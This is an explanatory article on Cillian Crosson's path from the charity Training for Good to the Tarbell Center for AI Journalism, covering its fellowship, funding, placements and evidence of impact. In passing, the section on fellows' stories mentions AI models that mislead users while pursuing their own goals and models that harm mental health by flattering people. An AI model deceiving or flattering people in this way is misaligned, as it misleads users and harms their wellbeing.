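# Cillian Crosson and the Tarbell Fellowship: training journalists to cover AI

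## From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson is the executive director of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays and trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence. Its main programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, lasts a year and places early-career journalists in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and Time. The Tarbell Center also makes grants for individual reporting projects, funds residencies for senior journalists and publishes Transformer, which covers AI. Crosson launched the fellowship in 2022 at Training for Good, a careers charity he had co-founded a year earlier.

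The fellowship is named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist who investigated John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Her series ran in McClure's magazine from 1902 to 1904 and filled 815 pages as a book, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. PBS describes her as a pioneer of investigative reporting and the foremost of the journalists Theodore Roosevelt called muckrakers. The fellowship probably took her name because of the parallel between the oil trust and today's AI companies. In an appeal for its grants fund, the Tarbell Center argued that democratic oversight of AI needs far more investigation of what those companies do.

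Crosson came to this work through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members prioritize the risks of AI. Much of the public record of Crosson's career is on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he posts as Cillian_. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism run the site and discussed its future in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025). Tarbell's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, also has close ties to the movement. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna fund the grantmaker, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

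### The incubator and the first year

Crosson studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin, taught in a primary school for two years and spent a year as training officer of NiteLine Dublin, a student mental health organisation. In 2021 he took part in Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which trains people for two months to start charities and then offers seed money to the teams it backs. The programme drew more than 2,000 applications that year, and 27 people from 16 countries completed it, as Joey reported in *Presenting* (2021), the incubator's announcement of the results. (Crosson's biography in a later Tarbell funding application gives the number of candidates as about 3,000.) The programme produced five charities, including one working on farmed shrimp and one on alcohol taxation. Training for Good received the largest of the five grants, $175,000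 of the $537,000 on offer.

Training for Good had three co-founders, who met on the programme. Jan-Willem van Putten had directed Effective Altruism Netherlands and worked as a management consultant. Steve Thompson, who joined half-time, had more than ten years' experience in corporate training. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*, a profile of the charity, lists Crosson and van Putten as directors and Thompson as head of training. Some later biographies of Crosson describe him as the founder without mentioning the other two.

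The founders introduced Training for Good on the EA Forum in October 2021 (on October 6, according to the forum's *Training for Good* topic page). They argued that the movement lacked skills and made poor use of its people. It had more than 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted a high-impact career, but many could not find a way into one. Its funding had also grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. The founders proposed to spend a year exploring whether training could close both gaps.

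The founders chose programmes in a way typical of the movement. They collected more than 40 ideas, scored them on weighted criteria (27% for how trainable the skill was, 8% for how neglected the area was) and roughly estimated the expected impact of the top ten. They selected four to pilot: salary negotiation for people who planned to donate much of what they earned, career planning for would-be civil servants, a retreat to bring experienced executives into the movement, and a course in grantmaking. They thought it about 65% likely that they would drop at least one of the four. Journalism was not among the pilots or on the list of possible later programmes.

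The first year differed considerably from the plan. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, the team designed and ran six programmes in nine months, but the executives' retreat was not among them. The additions included subsidised coaching for 20 leaders and promising individuals in the movement, a three-day bootcamp for aspiring entrepreneurs, and the Red Team Challenge, in which 35 people in ten teams looked for flaws in important EA ideas. On December 1, 2021, Crosson also asked the forum which high-impact roles members of the movement were failing to enter, and why. That question was closer to the organisation's eventual purpose than most of its programmes at the time.

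### The EU Tech Policy Fellowship

A seventh programme changed Training for Good's direction. Van Putten announced it on March 30, 2022, in *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. It was for EU citizens, mostly students near the end of their degrees and recent graduates, who wanted to work on the regulation of emerging technologies, especially AI and cybersecurity. Fellows would spend six weeks in a part-time remote study group on AI governance and technology policy, then a week in Brussels for workshops and introductions. They would then take one of two tracks. The first was a placement of about three months at an organisation working on European technology regulation; van Putten had agreed places with the think tanks The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, among others. The second was a month of paid support for people applying for jobs at the European Commission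 or in party politics. Most stipends would be between €1,250 and €1,750 a month, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, supported the first year.

Van Putten reasoned that many good candidates never applied for policy jobs because they lacked contacts or confidence, and that a small push at the start of a career might change the rest of it.

Twelve fellows began in June 2022. The summary of Training for Good's November 2022 update puts seven of them at think tanks, but its detailed breakdown lists six on placements, four receiving support for job applications and two pursuing other goals, such as a doctorate at Stanford. Asked whether they would recommend the programme, fellows gave it an average of 4.9 out of 5. Van Putten opened applications for a second, longer edition that month with Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*. Placements grew to about five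 months, and the subject narrowed to "mainly AI".

### The Tarbell Fellowship and the narrowing of November 2022

Crosson opened applications for the journalism programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, on September 2, 2022, before the first EU fellows had finished their placements. As first advertised, it was for early-career journalists who wanted to cover important topics such as global poverty and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and did not yet focus on AI. It offered a stipend, a mentor and a two-week summit in Oxford. More than 950 people applied.

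On November 15 Crosson published "Training for Good - Update & Plans for 2023", announcing that the charity would keep the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, the Tarbell Fellowship and a third programme still in development. It would stop running the six others. The careers course for policy work had led to several job changes, and Crosson handed it to former trainees and interns.

He gave reasons for doubting two of the others. Negotiating for Good, the salary course, had been popular with its 35 participants, whose confidence in their negotiating skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5. But Crosson was unsure that it did any good overall. A successful negotiator might stay in a job that allowed only modest donations when direct work would have suited them better, or might pass up a more lucrative career such as trading. Impact Grantmaking, with about ten participants, had largely failed as a pilot.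 Most had no money to give away, so they could not apply what they learned. Crosson added that a regranting programme from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had probably met much of the need. That was a fair reason when the charity dropped the course, but FTX filed for bankruptcy four days before the update appeared.

The team narrowed its work partly because it had spread itself thinly and partly to get feedback sooner. After a course in skills or career planning, participants are still several steps from a new career. A placement removes some of those steps, and the organisers can see within about six months whether anyone is being offered a job. Crosson also described a "portfolio approach", in which the movement should spread its people across many kinds of career because returns diminish in any one of them and nobody knows which is best. Policy and journalism were good candidates for this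 kind of help because both were potentially influential and unusually hard to enter.

The evidence behind this decision was thin. Training for Good called the EU fellowship its most valuable programme by far when it had run one cohort of twelve, half of whom were still on their placements. The founders had promised in 2021 to compare participants with similar control groups, but the update includes only ratings and placement counts, with no such comparison. Crosson did plan an outside review for the second half of 2023, partly to guard against motivated reasoning, and said the results could lead the charity to favour one fellowship over the other or close either.

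The team had no stated background in journalism, but Crosson wrote in the update that running a fellowship successfully did not seem to require expertise in the career itself. In his view, it required the ability to spot suitable entry-level openings, arrange placements with partner organisations and choose good candidates, and the team thought it was unusually strong at partnerships. The Tarbell Fellowship thus began as an attempt to repeat in journalism what van Putten's programme appeared to have done in Brussels.

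### Two organisations

Over the following year both fellowships came to focus on AI. In August 2023 Crosson advertised for someone to design AI training for early-career journalists and EU policymakers, and on September 28 he opened the 2024 Tarbell Fellowship only to people interested in covering AI. By then the two programmes had very little in common besides AI, since one dealt with newsrooms and the other with Brussels think tanks.

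Crosson moved to separate them on December 6, 2023, when he advertised for an executive director and an EU policy lead to launch a new organisation, Talos Institute. Talos was to spin out of Training for Good in 2024, with the EU Tech Policy Fellowship as its main programme. About 30 people had completed the fellowship by then, and Training for Good intended to double its size by running two cohorts a year. Open Philanthropy was the main funder, and the money would last until about December 2024. The executive director would have full responsibility for the new organisation and could rename it.

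Eleven months later Crosson was still in charge. *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, a funding appeal by David Conrad, the organisation's talent lead, listed Crosson as interim executive director. It explained that he was leaving to concentrate on Tarbell and that a new chief executive would be hired in 2025. Either the first search had found nobody or the appointment had not lasted. Chiara Gerosa, a former AI policy adviser in the British government, directed the fellowship, and Francesca Sheeka was EU Tech Policy Lead, the post Crosson had advertised the previous December.

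The 2023 advertisement presented Talos as an offshoot of Training for Good, but Talos Network (2024) described itself as "formerly Training for Good". According to Conrad's appeal, which gives the clearest account, Training for Good had split into Talos Network and Tarbell, each with a budget above $1.5 million in 2024.

At the time of the split, Talos had reserves only until January 2025 and was looking for most of its $2.9 million annual budget. Conrad's appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, raised nothing. Talos survived and grew, and applications rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort. In November 2025, Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* reported that, by its own count, 58 of 83 alumni had jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Talos still drew most of its budget from Coefficient Giving, and saw this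 reliance as an obstacle to placing fellows in European governments. The alumni figure doesn't show whether these fellows do more to reduce the risks of AI than whoever would otherwise have got the jobs, a question one reader of the appeal raised.

By 2026 Talos Network had 130 alumni and was preparing its own incubation programme for new AI policy organisations, due to start in February 2027. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, recommended a $129,000 grant for the fellowship in *Talos Network* (2026), published that July.

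Tarbell became a separate legal entity more gradually. In July 2024 it was already advertising under its own name for a fellowship manager, an operations manager and a special projects manager, all reporting to Crosson as executive director (Tarbell, 2024). It did not yet have its own charitable status. For donations in the United States it operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as"). Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charitable trust, was its fiscal sponsor, which meant it received tax-deductible gifts on Tarbell's behalf. So for a time Tarbell was raising money under the name Training for Good while Talos presented itself as that charity's successor.

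This arrangement ended sometime between the second half of 2024 and September 2025. The fundraising page that names the sponsor lists Tarbell Grants as a running programme, so it dates from after July 2024, when those grants were still "coming soon". A later page describes The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. as an independent public charity with its own tax number. That page includes the appeal for $200,000 in matched donations that the Tarbell Center was also promoting on Manifund in September 2025.

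By then Crosson had colleagues with the newsroom experience that Training for Good had lacked. Leah Harrison, who had worked at Bloomberg for more than two decades as a reporter, editor and trainer, ran partnerships with news outlets. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, had come to Tarbell as a journalist in residence in 2024 and stayed to build Transformer. Sawyer Bernath, previously head of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, ran operations.

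## Crosson's case that journalism reduces the risks of AI

Crosson's own argument for journalism is short. The fullest version takes up a few paragraphs of *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (2023), the post that opened applications for the first edition of the fellowship devoted to AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could be catastrophic. Researchers could lose control of it, malicious people could turn it into a weapon, and persuasive misinformation could undermine democracy. These dangers get much less attention than they deserve.
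2. Few of the people who want to reduce these risks become journalists.
3. Journalists can lead the public debate on AI, draw attention to specific policy proposals and safety standards, and hold the major AI companies to account in public.
4. Many more people should therefore consider journalism, and an extra reporter who understands AI is worth paying for.

Crosson left the second half of step 4 implicit, but it follows from his "portfolio approach" of the previous November, under which a movement with many researchers and hardly any reporters should want another reporter. The argument holds only if journalists have the influence described in step 3. Crosson gave no evidence of that influence in the post, not even an example of a story that had changed something. He said he expected to publish a more detailed case soon. A new employee posted the closest thing to one on the forum 17 months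 later.

### From reducing risk to navigating AI

The fellowship's stated purpose has changed. Crosson's first advertisement, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (2022), was for journalists "intent on improving the world", who would take an "impact-focused perspective" into major newsrooms. Two months later, Training for Good wrote that such journalists could encourage good policies and "inspire readers to take specific high-impact actions". That is close to campaigning, though not yet for AI safety. The 2023 post narrowed the subject to AI but kept the purpose. Fellows would focus public conversation on the most important risks.

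The Tarbell Center now describes its mission as supporting journalism that "helps society navigate the emergence of increasingly advanced AI". In its profile on the jobs site Idealist, it lists the questions society has to settle: who develops AI, what problems they design it to solve, who benefits, and how to mitigate the risks. Risk, once the reason for the programme, is now one of several questions. The Center also promises to choose whom it funds based on merit and understanding, "not ideological alignment".

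The earlier motive still shows in the Tarbell Center's fundraising. In a 2025 appeal to the general public, it discussed deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams alongside engineered pandemics and human extinction, and conceded that the companies' talk of human-level AI "may simply be marketing hype". On Manifund, where AI safety researchers are among the donors, it was more specific about what would go wrong without strong AI journalism. Companies could break their voluntary safety commitments unnoticed, lobbying against regulation would stay hidden, early incidents that pointed to worse ones would go unrecognised, and decision-makers would lack information they needed. The Center wanted newsrooms to treat AI with at least the urgency they give climate change. Its EA Forum profile gives the "navigate" mission as its description and lists "Public communication on AI safety" among its interests.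 The new wording probably reflects a broader idea of the job and a broader audience, with Crosson's original concern still in place.

### Two colleagues' versions

On February 19, 2025, an EA Forum user posting as "michel" made the longer case in *The Case for Journalism on AI*. Michel had recently started work at the Tarbell Center but wrote the post in a personal capacity, and colleagues did not review it. The post also advertised the 2025 fellowship, which closed to applications nine days later.

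Michel supplied the examples that Crosson's post had lacked. Close reporting by the EU-focused news site Euractiv on the negotiations over the EU's AI Act may have helped persuade policymakers to keep general-purpose models within the law's scope. The technology site 404 Media found that a platform backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was generating images that might count as child pornography, and a cloud provider stopped working with the platform. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times article on the race to "god-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Vox exposed non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI, which the company promptly changed.

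These examples vary in strength. The Vox and 404 Media stories each exposed a specific practice and a company responded, so the reporting plausibly made the difference. Michel conceded in a footnote that the evidence for the Euractiv example was anecdotal. Hogarth was an investor, and his article was an essay calling for the race to slow down, so it is a better example of advocacy in a newspaper than of the journalism Tarbell trains people to do. Michel did not credit any of the four to a Tarbell fellow, so they are better evidence that journalists can matter than that an additional journalist would.

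Michel also explained why newsrooms would not produce enough of this work on their own. Publishers that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for slow, in-depth reporting. AI is a technically and politically difficult subject, and journalists rarely get time off to learn it. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. In an earlier appeal, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the Tarbell Center put the number of full-time AI reporters at "just a few dozen". Both are rough guesses that depend on who counts as an AI reporter.

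Michel wrote that journalism had become so neglected that grantmakers valued one more AI journalist above one more AI policy researcher or technical alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend). Even if Michel is right, the grantmakers' preference doesn't show that journalists achieve more, because funders who accept Crosson's argument would want more journalists whether or not the argument is correct.

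Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, defended the work on different grounds in an October 2025 post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*. Crosson had asked for a post of this kind while the Center was hiring two people to run the fellowship, but did not review it. Bernath asked why anyone should bother with newspapers when so much of the public watches streams and listens to podcasts.

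Tarbell concentrates on text journalism, especially at prestigious outlets with a long history, because it sees news reporting as the basis for other forms of communication. People can learn about an event by seeing it or hearing from a friend who did, but they learn about few events this way. They can read a press release, but companies and governments issue those for their own purposes. Otherwise they depend on a professional reporter, even if they hear about the event from a podcaster. Readers who distrust a newspaper's politics will still generally believe it when it reports an earthquake, which gives people with very different views some common facts to argue about. Bernath thought somebody should certainly make TikTok videos too, but not Tarbell.

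Bernath limited the claim to specific, isolated events and said it applied much less to analysis or to the framing of a story. In AI coverage, a reporter can establish whether OpenAI changed a contract, but judging whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is an early warning of disaster takes interpretation, and Bernath would expect readers to be much less willing to take a newspaper's word for that. Yet recognising such warnings is one of the main things the Center tells donors that expert reporters will do.

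### From a story to its effects

An extra reporter reduces risk only if the reporter's stories get people's attention, change what they know or want, and eventually change what governments or companies do. The evidence for each of these steps is weaker than for the one before.

The evidence for Crosson's case is strongest on whether journalism draws attention to a subject. Measuring the influence of news is hard because outlets tend to cover whatever already interests their readers. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to let them choose publication dates at random. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 rounds, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area,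 such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for the stories to run and used the other for comparison. Journalists kept control of what they wrote.

Publication led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. The effect was similar across population groups. The Harvard Gazette reported that discussion rose by more than 62%, which makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the increase over the whole week was about 9%. That is still a large effect for about three small outlets. The Gazette also reported that such stories could move the balance of opinion in those discussions by several percentage points.

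This is encouraging for Tarbell, since its fellows work at outlets with far larger audiences than most of those in the experiment. But AI was not among the 11 policy areas. Several outlets also coordinated their publication, whereas a fellow normally writes for one outlet. And people who post about a subject may not have learned anything from the story that prompted them.

In a more recent study, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) tested what readers learn. They worked with Focus Online, a German news portal that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. They ran four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, with between 3,251 and 4,296 participants in each. Participants saw either a true or a false story, presented either as news or as sponsored content, which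 anyone can pay to place. The researchers then compared participants' factual knowledge, political attitudes and policy preferences.

Seeing a true story instead of a false one had a large effect on what people knew but almost no effect, at least in the short term, on their attitudes or the policies they wanted. If the same holds for AI, accurate reporting will leave readers better informed without quickly making them want stricter safety rules. The effect on knowledge was only modestly larger for news than for sponsored content. This complicates Bernath's argument, because AI companies can buy sponsored content, and readers might learn almost as readily from it.

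The outlets Tarbell favours are also losing their place as the first source of news. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of US adults said they would turn first to their preferred news organisation for information about a breaking event, down from 54% in 2018. In the same poll, 28% would turn first to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to an AI chatbot. Trust in national newspapers is also limited. Government Technology reported on a November 2025 survey of 1,501 US adults by Proof Strategies, a public relations firm, in which 39% trusted information from national newspapers, compared with 51% for local television and 37% for AI searches. These polls covered news and information in general, and people may use different sources for a technical subject like AI. Bernath's argument is also a partial answer, since much of what people find through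 search engines and social media began as a newspaper report.

Journalism could still make AI safer without changing public opinion. After the Vox story, OpenAI changed its agreements without voters having to change their minds. Anand and colleagues also cite research linking high-quality news media to less corruption and more responsive governments. Much of the Center's 2025 appeal relies on this kind of pressure, with reporters checking whether companies keep their safety commitments and who is lobbying against regulation. This looks like the strongest part of Crosson's case, but it still rests on analogy. Neither experiment measured any change in law, company practice or the safety of a technology. Tarbell's main numerical goal doesn't measure such changes either. The Center wants to have supported 10,000 high-quality AI stories at major outlets by 2030, having earlier aimed for 1,000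 by 2029.

### Whether AI reporting needs the money

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the Center in a November 2025 guide for donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in its database of AI safety grants, includes the review. Mowshowitz was unsure whether AI reporting needed more investment, or whether people trying to do it needed fellowships, because there was more technology reporting every day and the newsletter never ran short of material. Mowshowitz still thought journalism in general needed to be better, considered Tarbell "pretty unique" and would have been happy for it to receive considerably more money.

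Michel's post gives the doubt some support. Michel wrote that newsrooms were cutting jobs overall, but that AI was one of the few subjects where they were trying to expand. If editors would have hired AI reporters anyway, a fellowship may affect who gets those jobs more than how many there are.

The Center's best answer is that a particular kind of reporting is in short supply. According to its 2025 appeal, even a technology desk that follows AI closely will tend to favour model releases and funding deals over long investigations, research findings and policy in countries such as China. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related point when recommending a $10,000 donation. Hobbhahn had spoken to several Tarbell journalists for their articles, and said they had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than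 the average journalist Hobbhahn dealt with. This is one donor's experience, but it is compatible with Mowshowitz's, because there can be plenty of AI reporting and still not enough good reporting.

### A cause and an open question

A more basic difficulty with Crosson's argument is that someone who funds journalism to reduce a particular risk already has a view about what is important, and a good reporter may come to a different one. Michel dealt with this by separating journalism from advocacy. Michel wrote that good journalism starts with questions rather than answers, and that people who only want to broadcast their conclusions should probably do something else.

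Michel's own post showed how hard it is to maintain this separation. One of its complaints about AI journalism was that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. One commenter replied that it would be "a huge mistake" to make support for AI journalism depend on views like this, and that the sceptical articles Michel had linked to seemed perfectly good. Michel called this "really fair pushback" and changed the complaint to say that most articles either accepted the companies' claims or dismissed them all, and that few presented the best arguments on both sides. That is a better criticism, because it applies to credulous reporters as much as to sceptical ones. Seven months later, the Center's appeal on Manifund still gave journalists' scepticism about transformative AI as a reason newsrooms would fall short. It said journalists were sceptical largely because they had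 not engaged deeply with the evidence.

Bernath went further than Michel and explained why Tarbell often funds reporting that its own staff disagree with. The staff are probably wrong about some things, Bernath said, and would not find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. If Tarbell filled newsrooms with believers in extinction risk and had them all write about superintelligence, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, and Bernath thought they would be right. Editors are also much more interested in ordinary AI stories. The grants programme reflects this breadth, with six focus areas in June 2026 that included AI's effects on jobs, its use by governments and militaries, and developments in China (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

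Bernath's first reason is the most convincing because it would apply even if nobody were watching. The second is partly tactical. Bernath worried that a reputation for manipulation would harm Tarbell and the wider effort to reduce extinction risk, so neutrality also helps the cause Tarbell is supposed to be neutral about. Breadth also weakens the argument Crosson made in 2023, since a story about AI and jobs may be excellent journalism and do nothing to stop anyone losing control of an AI system. Such a story does fit the later mission of helping society navigate AI, a more modest aim that open-ended reporting is more likely to achieve.

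## How the fellowship works and what it has produced

A Tarbell fellow spends a summer learning to report on AI, then nine months doing so at a news organisation, at the Tarbell Center's expense. The first class, in 2023, had seven fellows. The Center planned 20 places for 2026. By then it was also recruiting a different kind of applicant.

### From application to newsroom

The process for the class of 2027-28 lasts about 20 months, from the opening of applications to the end of the placement. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page gives the dates, and a notice on the jobs site Mediabistro for the previous round adds some details.

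1. **Application** (September 28 to November 22, 2026). In the previous round, applicants sent a CV, short written answers and one to three writing samples.
2. **Work test** (December to January). Last time this was a timed writing task on AI journalism that took two to four hours.
3. **Interview with Tarbell** (January to February).
4. **Interviews with newsrooms** (February to March). The Center settles on its fellows in late March.
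5. **AI Journalism Fundamentals** (June 7 to August 6, 2027). This is a remote, full-time course in both AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments.
6. **Summit** (provisionally August 16 to 20). Fellows meet in person for a week of speakers, workshops and networking, and the Center covers travel and accommodation.
7. **Placement** (September 2027 to May 2028). Fellows work as full-time reporters, and some may stay for another year.

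Editors choose their own fellow, but only from candidates whom Tarbell has already tested and interviewed.

Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the host city's cost of living. Senior fellows earn $115,000 to $135,000. The Center picks them for the strength of their record and requires at least seven years' professional experience. In September 2026 the partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London and five American cities. Applicants generally need the right to work there already, since the Center rarely sponsors visas and can do so only if the host agrees.

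Tarbell pays the fellow and the host's editors direct the work, so a newsroom gets an AI reporter for roughly the cost of supervising one. Semafor's media editor, Tani (2025), reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that The Verge treats its fellows largely as junior employees. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answered to editors there, not to Tarbell. The hosts also fact-check fellows' stories like any others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

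### Higher pay and more experienced applicants

Crosson, posting as Cillian_, advertised much more modest terms for the 2024 fellowship. The table compares them with the terms in the Tarbell Fellowship's call for its 2025 class, those in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025), and the current terms.

| Class | Fellows' pay | Senior fellows' pay | Course | Summit |
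|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35,000–50,000 | – | 8 weeks, about 10 hours a week | Two weeks, Oxford |
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 | – | 10 weeks | One week, San Francisco |
| 2026 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 | 10 weeks | One week, San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2027-28 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 | 9 weeks, full-time | One week |

The lowest salary on offer for 2027-28 is 50% higher than the highest stipend in 2024. A recent graduate might have accepted $35,000 to get into a newsroom, but a reporter with a mortgage probably would not. In 2024 the programme openly sought beginners, promising in its advertisement to "prioritise potential over experience". It now says it is for "journalists and subject-matter experts", and has raised the experience required of senior fellows from five years to seven.

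The course has changed in a similar direction. In 2024 it was a part-time study group on the technology and governance of AI. The current version also teaches journalism and is full-time, so fellows have to leave their jobs by June. This suggests that Tarbell wants fellows who can be useful to a newsroom from the first day, whether they come from reporting or a technical field. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) describes the goal as giving newsrooms "the capacity they need" to cover AI.

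The Center has also changed how it describes the views of a good candidate. The ideal applicant for 2025 was "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". For 2026, it was someone "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, and the 2027-28 fellowship only requires an interest in covering it. The 2026 call also dropped a sentence saying that people who want to reduce the risks of AI neglect journalism. The latest change may partly reflect a different audience, because the earlier calls appeared on the EA Forum and the current page is for everyone. But the 2025 and 2026 calls were both written for the forum, so the change between them was probably deliberate. The new wording widens the field to include reporters who have no settled view on whether AI is dangerous.

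### The classes so far

Crosson's team chose the seven fellows of 2023 from more than 950 applicants. Of the five full-time fellows, three went to Time, one went to the news site Coda, and one freelanced with the New Yorker.

In a funding application written before the 2024 class was chosen, Tarbell described what four of the five did next. Time hired one, who expected to cover global development. Semafor hired another, who expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. A third had philanthropic funding to report on the risks of AI, and the New Yorker freelancer was about to publish an article on intimate partner violence. Only one of the four, then, planned to concentrate on AI. The Tarbell Fellowship's first call had not been limited to AI, so this was not a failure, but it makes the first class weak evidence about how well a programme for AI reporters works.

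Tarbell expected to take five fellows in 2024 and took seven, according to the Washington Examiner. A fundraising page titled *Tarbell* lists MIT Technology Review, The Information and Time among that year's hosts. The 2025 class had 16 fellows, at hosts ranging from the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post to small specialist publications such as ChinaTalk, Lawfare and Platformer. For 2026 the Center planned 20 places, five of them for senior fellows, and that class started work in newsrooms in September. The partner newsrooms now include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, USA Today and Scientific American.

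At least one placement failed. Semafor took on a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani mentioned this briefly and gave no reason, so the problem may have been the fellow, the newsroom or the fit between them. The episode is some evidence that hosts feel free to end an arrangement that costs them little. It also shows that the number of placements, which the Center put at 25 in September 2025, does not measure how much journalism the fellows produce.

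### What fellows have written

The fellow at the South China Morning Post published two stories within a few days of each other in October 2025. The first reported that a Chinese technology firm had become more efficient at research after adopting AI. The second covered a study that found AI models could harm people's mental health by flattering them too much. Both are ordinary technology reporting rather than campaigning.

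The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 class's articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Fellows wrote about deepfakes, data centres' energy use, chatbots that might enable self-harm or eating disorders, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals. One fellow, at NBC News, reported on OpenAI's legal tactics against its critics. The Examiner found only "a handful" of stories about beneficial uses of AI. It gave no figures and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have similar interests.

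Tani was uneasy about the funding but credited fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops" and wrote that some of their stories had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is significant because the company presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the large AI companies and has many admirers in the effective altruism movement.

Former fellows have also kept reporting. Rocket Drew, whom Tarbell placed at The Information, was still writing there in May 2026, when the site published Drew's list of highlights from Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI.

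Much of this is daily beat reporting rather than the long investigations that the Center says newsrooms lack time for. A fellow on a nine-month placement who has to file whatever the desk needs may not have time for them either. The fellowship probably does more to train people who could do such investigations later than to produce them now, so it matters what happens to fellows afterwards.

### The 42% who found jobs

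In its September 2025 appeal on Manifund, the Tarbell Center reported that 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism roles at leading outlets. It did not say how many alumni it had counted, but the number was almost certainly small. The 16 fellows of 2025 were just starting their placements, which leaves the five full-time fellows of 2023 and the seven of 2024. Five out of 12 is 41.7%, and no smaller group could give a percentage that rounds to 42%.

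If the denominator was 12, one more job would have raised the figure to 50%, and one fewer would have cut it to 33%. In its 2025 public appeal, the Center left out "full-time" and gave the figure as 42% of all alumni. If the other two members of the 2023 class count as alumni and did not get such jobs, the proportion is five out of 14, or 36%.

The measure is also loose because the Center did not define "leading outlet" and an alumnus could qualify without covering AI. The two people Time and Semafor hired from the first class probably both count, although neither expected to focus on AI. But the figure excludes alumni who were freelancing or whose placements Tarbell had extended for a year, and some of them may have found permanent jobs since.

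Crosson had set a stricter test in the earlier funding application, but with a low pass mark. He thought it 60% likely that at least one in five of the 2024 fellows would be working at a major newsroom in five years' time. He defined a major newsroom as one with more than five million monthly readers, and required at least a fifth of the person's writing to be about AI. He was expecting a class of five, so a single success would have been enough, and he was allowing a 40% chance that there would be none. If the fellows' chances were equal and independent, that implies odds of about 17% for each of them:

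1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ ≈ 0.6

This was a sober forecast for a very competitive profession. Five jobs out of 12 looks rather good by comparison, although the two figures measure different things, because many people get a first job in journalism and leave within five years.

Even a precise figure from a large sample would not show how many of these people would have become journalists anyway. Tarbell accepts fewer than one in a hundred applicants, partly for their writing, and those it accepts would presumably do better than average without any help. In the review on Manifund's database, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts whether such people need fellowships. But NBC News announced major layoffs a month after its fellow started, so it seems unlikely that it would have created the same job with its own money.

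The Center could learn more by following the candidates who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed out. They would have passed the same work test and first interview as the fellows. The fewer of them who were covering AI for major outlets two years later, the more the fellowship would be adding. The comparison would be imperfect because editors presumably choose the stronger candidates, but it would be far more informative than a percentage of alumni.

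Senior fellows will make the employment figure even less useful. Someone with seven years' experience will probably have a journalism job after the fellowship whatever happens during it, so the percentage could rise without the programme achieving more. A better measure for senior fellows is whether they keep covering AI and do it better than before.

### Grants, residencies and Transformer

In 2023 Crosson expected Tarbell to expand by working with more individual journalists. He proposed an annual conference in Oxford and Tarbell Voices, a six-month programme in which Tarbell would train 10 to 20 people, edit their articles and help place them in major outlets. Neither was among the four main programmes the Center listed in 2025. It had instead added three others, which mostly support people who are already established.

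The reporting grants pay for particular stories. They range from $1,000 to $15,000 and had supported more than 25 projects by September 2025. One was an investigation of the American weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico. Another was "Power Hungry", MIT Technology Review's work on AI and energy. Projects like these are closer to long investigations than to a fellow's daily reporting.

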